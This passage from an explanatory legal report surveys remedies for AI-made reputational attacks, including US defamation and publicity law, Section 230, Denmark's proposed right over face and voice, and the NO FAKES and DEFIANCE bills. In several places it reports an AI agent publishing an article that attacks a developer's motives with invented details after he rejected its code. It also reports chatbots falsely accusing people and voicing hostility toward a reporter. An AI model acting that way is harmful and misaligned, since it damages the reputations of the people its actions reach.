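The ban mostly doesn't cover someone who makes these images with his own software, because he isn't letting another user access it or making pictures on anyone's behalf. If the images show an adult and he never shares them, Minnesota's laws on sharing don't apply either. A law against creating such images, which Britain has, would cover him, but it would be hard to enforce because police would usually have to search his computer to learn that the images exist.

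A ban on tools can still reduce the number of people who try. Kelley told legislators that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and make a pornographic fake in the time it takes to walk between lessons. A phone app makes that possible, but it would be much harder with a model that the child had to find, install and run on a suitable computer. Many of the people who make these images are teenagers, so making the tools harder to get could prevent many attacks even if it didn't stop a determined adult. Even Strahler, who was as determined as any known offender, seems to have relied heavily on web-based models, which a company had to host.

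This effect will probably shrink as home computers improve and models become easier to install. It is also hard to measure, because RAINN's figure of 24 million users of nudification apps in a single month covers only services that leave a record of visits. The count would fall by the same amount whether users stopped or switched to software at home.

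## Legal remedies when the fabrication is not sexual

The Take It Down Act and Minnesota's ban cover only intimate images. Someone whose cloned voice is used to make racist remarks, or who is accused of theft in an AI-generated article, usually has to bring a civil suit under laws much older than AI. Denmark's government and some members of the US Congress want to give people a new right over imitations of their face and voice, but neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

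### What a defamation plaintiff has to prove

The main claim in the United States is defamation, which falls under state law within First Amendment limits set by the Supreme Court. The target has to prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, was at fault, and caused damage.

A statement of fact is one that evidence can prove or disprove. Anyone who passes off a cloned-voice clip as genuine implies as fact that the target spoke those words. The Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), where a psychoanalyst accused a journalist of inventing quotations. The justices recognised that a made-up quotation can harm someone by attributing to them an attitude they don't hold, which is how the Pikesville recording harmed Eric Eiswert. The target must still prove that the recording is fake, which may take a forensic expert.

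An AI-written article can be harder to sue over. The First Amendment protects opinions that don't imply a false fact, and calling someone prejudiced is usually an opinion. MJ Rathbun's article mainly attacked Scott Shambaugh's motives, so a judge would probably treat most of it as opinion. If the article had claimed he took a bribe to reject the code, he would have a much stronger case. The details the agent invented would help him only if they were also damaging.

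Publication requires only one recipient, so Dazhon Darien's email to two teachers was enough, as is a blog post read by a single stranger. The operator of an AI agent may argue that they published nothing themselves. Under the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, careless communication also counts as publication. The same is true when people know that defamatory material is on property they control and unreasonably leave it there, a rule that courts have applied to graffiti on a tavern wall. An operator who learns of an agent's article and leaves it up is in a similar position, though no court is known to have applied the rule to an agent.

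The fault a target must prove depends on whether they are a public figure. A private person generally has to show at least negligence. Public figures, such as politicians, have to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Many politicians who sue newspapers fail to prove this, but it is the easiest element to prove against a forger, because someone who types words into a voice-cloning website knows that the target never said them. It is harder to prove when an AI agent wrote the article and its operator never read it. The operator may have been careless without knowing that anything in it was false, so a public figure could lose a case that a private person would win.

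Damage includes lost income, distress and loss of standing. Many states let a jury presume damage when the statement concerns someone's fitness for their job. On matters of public concern, the Supreme Court allows presumed damages only with proof of actual malice, and knowingly making a forgery is such proof. A principal who lost his post within hours of a recording's release has strong evidence of harm, while the target of an article that few people read may win very little.

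### False light and the right of publicity

False light covers untrue and highly offensive portrayals, such as a synthetic video in which a private citizen tearfully describes an illness she doesn't have, even if they don't lower anyone's opinion of the person. The plaintiff usually has to show that the portrayal reached the public at large, so a clip sent only to an employer doesn't qualify, although it would count as publication in a defamation suit. Several states, including Texas, Florida and New York, don't recognise the claim.

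The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, face and, in many states, voice. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford for hiring a sound-alike to imitate her in a car advertisement. A reputational attacker normally sells nothing, so the claim fails in most states. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is an exception. It prohibits making someone's voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that they haven't authorised it, and this part of the Act isn't confined to advertising. A Tennessee principal in Eiswert's position could have used it once the clip was on social media. Neither kind of law fits a fabricated article well, because an article doesn't imitate anyone's voice or face.

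### Finding the attacker and collecting the money

A target who doesn't know who made the fake can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for subpoenas. The platform hands over the internet address behind the account, and the internet provider then names the subscriber. Because anonymous speech has constitutional protection, courts in many states, including Maryland, first require the target to notify the author and show evidence for the claim. The target may still be unable to identify the attacker if the provider has deleted its logs or the attacker used a service that hides addresses. Shambaugh would have needed to follow this process to sue the agent's anonymous operator.

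Maryland also gives people only one year to sue for defamation. Eiswert filed about nine days before the first anniversary of the email to the teachers. Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal, sued in June 2026 over a clip from January 2024, so she will have to overcome that limit to pursue her defamation claim.

Section 230 usually protects platforms from liability because it bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In the leading case, an unknown person posted advertisements on AOL in 1995 for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's first name and telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with them but received a flood of abuse, including death threats. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even though he had told the company about the posts. Because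 Section 230 also covers users, it protects many people who share a fake they did not make, and could block a suit against an Instagram account that only reposted a clip.

Section 230 can still protect a platform after the victim wins against the author. A San Francisco lawyer, Dawn Hassell, won more than $550,000 from a former client over Yelp reviews after the client failed to defend the case. The judge also ordered Yelp to remove the reviews, but in 2018 the California Supreme Court held that Section 230 barred that order.

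The author may also be unable to pay. Suppose a jury awards $200,000 against someone who takes home $3,000 a month. Federal law generally caps wage seizures by creditors at 25%, or $750 a month, so collecting the award would take more than 22 years, even without interest. Few lawyers would take the case for a third of the proceeds, which would be $250 a month, and a target who pays by the hour can spend more than the defendant will ever own. Many states also let defendants in suits over public speech ask for early dismissal and recover their legal fees, which makes suing riskier for a politician.

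Employers and other institutions can afford to pay, which helps explain why Eiswert sued the school system as well as Darien and reached a settlement. But in such a suit, the plaintiff must prove that the institution itself did something wrong.

Most targets want the material removed more than they want money. In defamation cases, American courts rarely order anyone to remove speech before a final ruling that it is unlawful, because an earlier order could suppress something true. A contested case commonly takes two years or more.

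No court is known to have awarded damages to the target of a deliberate, non-sexual reputational attack made with AI. The nearest case is from Germany, where in August 2025 a Berlin court awarded €4,000 to a well-known voice actor, the German voice of Bruce Willis, after a YouTube channel used an AI imitation of his voice in two videos. The court based the amount on the licence fee he could have charged. Under that method, someone whose voice has no market value, such as a teacher, could claim almost nothing.

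### Denmark's proposed right over face and voice

Denmark's three governing parties and six others agreed on 26 June 2025 to stop people from sharing realistic imitations of others without consent. The English text of the resulting bill, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, adds a section 73a under which realistic digital imitations of someone's physical characteristics, including appearance and voice, "may not be made available to the general public" without that person's consent. The protection lasts until 50 years after the person's death and covers foreigners as well as Danes. A separate section protects performers against imitations of their performances.

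A target would no longer have to prove fault, lost income or a false statement of fact, the requirements that make defamation suits slow. The imitation would not have to show anything disgraceful either. The target would only have to show that it is realistic and digitally made, that it depicts them and that they didn't agree to it. The main dispute in a case like Pikesville would remain, because the school system there had to decide whether the recording was digitally made. A guilty person could also exploit the liar's dividend by reporting a genuine recording as a forgery to have it removed.

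Section 73a exempts caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and criticism of those in power or of society, but not if the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The draft's commentary lists reputation among those interests, so adding the word "satire" would not by itself protect an attacker. A member of the Danish parliament, in a written question to the culture minister (Folketinget, *Spørgsmål 29*), raised the think tank Justitia's complaint that Danish law doesn't clearly define "misinformation", which could leave satirists unsure of what they may publish.

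Someone turned a picture from the profile of the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told the news agency Ritzau that the video may have carried a satire label but that she still found it intrusive, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). She expects courts to decide where satire ends and concedes that they will find it difficult.

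Denmark already punishes many such fakes. According to the draft's commentary, a video edited to make someone appear to say something they did not can count as identity theft, which carries up to six months in prison. Defamation carries up to one year, or two for serious false accusations and for some that spread through mass media. But victims normally have to bring these prosecutions themselves, and a conviction comes too late to stop the material from spreading.

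The new right is mainly a way to get material removed from platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a company that receives notice of illegal content must act promptly or risk losing its protection from liability. National law partly determines what is illegal, so section 73a would let a target report an imitation without persuading the platform that it is defamatory. Notes from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describe the draft as a legal basis for using these notice procedures. The EU rules also let the person who posted the material contest its removal, a safeguard that the American Take It Down Act lacks.

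*Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a summary by the Swedish law firm Lindahl, lists removal orders and civil damages among the remedies in Denmark's draft law, but no criminal penalty. The draft extends the Copyright Act's compensation rule only to imitations of performances, so an ordinary person would apparently have to claim under Denmark's general law of damages and prove a loss.

The Danish text has clear gaps when applied to the attacks in earlier sections. It would cover the Pikesville clip on social media but probably not the email to two teachers, which didn't reach the general public. It wouldn't cover an AI-written article, because text doesn't imitate a physical characteristic. The political agreement, published by the Danish Ministry of Culture, limits the rules to Denmark, so a platform could comply by hiding a video there and leaving it up elsewhere. The draft doesn't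 automatically apply in Greenland either, although Stampe's examples include hundreds of fake posts about Greenland that misused the politician Karsten Hønge.

Denmark missed the draft's start date of 1 July 2026. In February, the European Commission had warned that the plan could breach EU rules and expand platforms' liability, and had questioned whether intellectual property law was the right way to protect personal characteristics, as Preiss (2026) reported in *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law*. The legal scholars Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) take up the same question in *Copyright or personality rights?*. Copyright has a practical advantage because platforms already have systems for handling copyright complaints, but it is an odd basis for a right meant to help people humiliated by forgeries.

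Stampe presented a revised bill on 8 October 2026. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the bill's exception for satire in much the same terms as the draft. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reports that she hoped it would take effect around the turn of the year. Parliament still had to approve it, and no final vote was known by early December.

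Other European countries have relied on criminal law. The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) reports that France punishes people who share AI-made images or words of someone without their consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such. In 2025, Italy made it a crime to spread some AI-altered content. A French target can ask the state to prosecute the forger, whereas the Danish bill mostly helps the target deal with the platform.

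### Two bills in Congress

The NO FAKES Act is the closest American equivalent to the Danish bill. It would give everyone a federal intellectual property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue over sexual forgeries but no other kind.

| | NO FAKES Act | DEFIANCE Act |
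|---|---|---|
| Fakes covered | Unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or visual likeness, sexual or not | Sexually explicit forgeries only |
| Whom the target could sue | People and companies that make or distribute the replica | People who make, distribute or solicit the forgery, or possess it with intent to distribute it |
| Platforms | Would have to remove unauthorised replicas | No new liability |
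| Would it cover the Pikesville recording? | Probably | No |
| Would it cover an AI-written article? | No | No |
| Progress | The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June 2026 | The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026 |

Section 230 doesn't protect platforms from federal intellectual property claims. Because NO FAKES calls its new right intellectual property, a target could use it against a platform where a defamation suit would fail. Courts disagree about whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property also covers state publicity rights. In 2021 a federal appeals court let Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, pursue Facebook under Pennsylvania law over an advertisement that used her photograph. Another appeals court had limited the exception to federal law.

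The bill's full name, the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, reflects its origins in the entertainment industry. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the bill would create a right that people can license, and this is its fourth appearance in about three years. Someone attacked by a colleague would have no reason to license that right, but could use it to sue and to demand removal. Earlier versions made exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody, so the sponsors of political advertisements like those about James Talarico could have argued that they were exempt.

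The committee vote was unanimous, but Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that three Republican senators, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised First Amendment concerns. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" instead of addressing the privacy harms of AI replicas. Her objection resembles the criticism of the 48-hour rule, but it is stronger against this bill because many imitations of politicians contribute to public debate, which non-consensual sexual images seldom do.

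Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reported that the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously during the uproar over Grok images. Victims would have ten years to sue, and damages could reach $250,000, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*. The House had not voted on the bill by July. NO FAKES was further from passage, because the full Senate had not voted on it and the House version was still in committee in June, according to the trade site Tech Jack Solutions.

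Neither bill was law in early December 2026, and no further vote on either was known. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### When a chatbot invents the accusation

Other lawsuits concern falsehoods that chatbots produced without any attacker. The best-known decision is *Walters v. OpenAI*, from a state trial court in Georgia. In 2023 Fred Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon found that this was false and did not publish it.

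Walters sued, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had shown him warnings about errors and he had the means to check. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or that it knew the answer was false. He also admitted that he had suffered no harm.

Other cases have clarified the law less. Microsoft's search engine mixed up an aerospace educator with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name, and in 2024 a court sent the resulting claim to private arbitration. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in 2025, and he then sued Google. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, also sued Google, because an AI-written search summary included a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as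 a result, which would give it the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. Neither suit against Google had produced a judgment by the end of 2025.

Some hostile output may not be defamatory. Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI Gossip*, discuss the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose, whose article about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot probably entered the training data of later models. Google's Gemini then described him as prone to sensationalism, and Meta's Llama 3 ended a long tirade with "I hate Kevin Roose". A court would probably consider both remarks opinion, like most of the agent's article about Shambaugh, but they might still put off an employer who read them.

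The Georgia ruling is therefore less discouraging than it looks for the target of a deliberate attack. OpenAI's winning arguments would each be weak if a forger made them, because a forged recording carries no warning that it may be wrong, its maker knows it is false, and the audience often acts on it. A win for Walters would also have given such a target limited help, since making AI companies liable for their models' mistakes doesn't identify an anonymous attacker or ensure that the attacker can pay damages.

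The two kinds of case overlap when a chatbot repeats an accusation that someone planted, as Shambaugh feared one might do when an employer asked about him. An AI company could claim Section 230 protection for quoting another person's article word for word, but the defence looks weaker if its model wrote a new summary and added to the accusation. The Georgia judge didn't have to decide this, because OpenAI hadn't relied on Section 230. A target should write to the company with proof that the accusation is false, because the company can then no longer say it didn't know if the model goes on repeating it.
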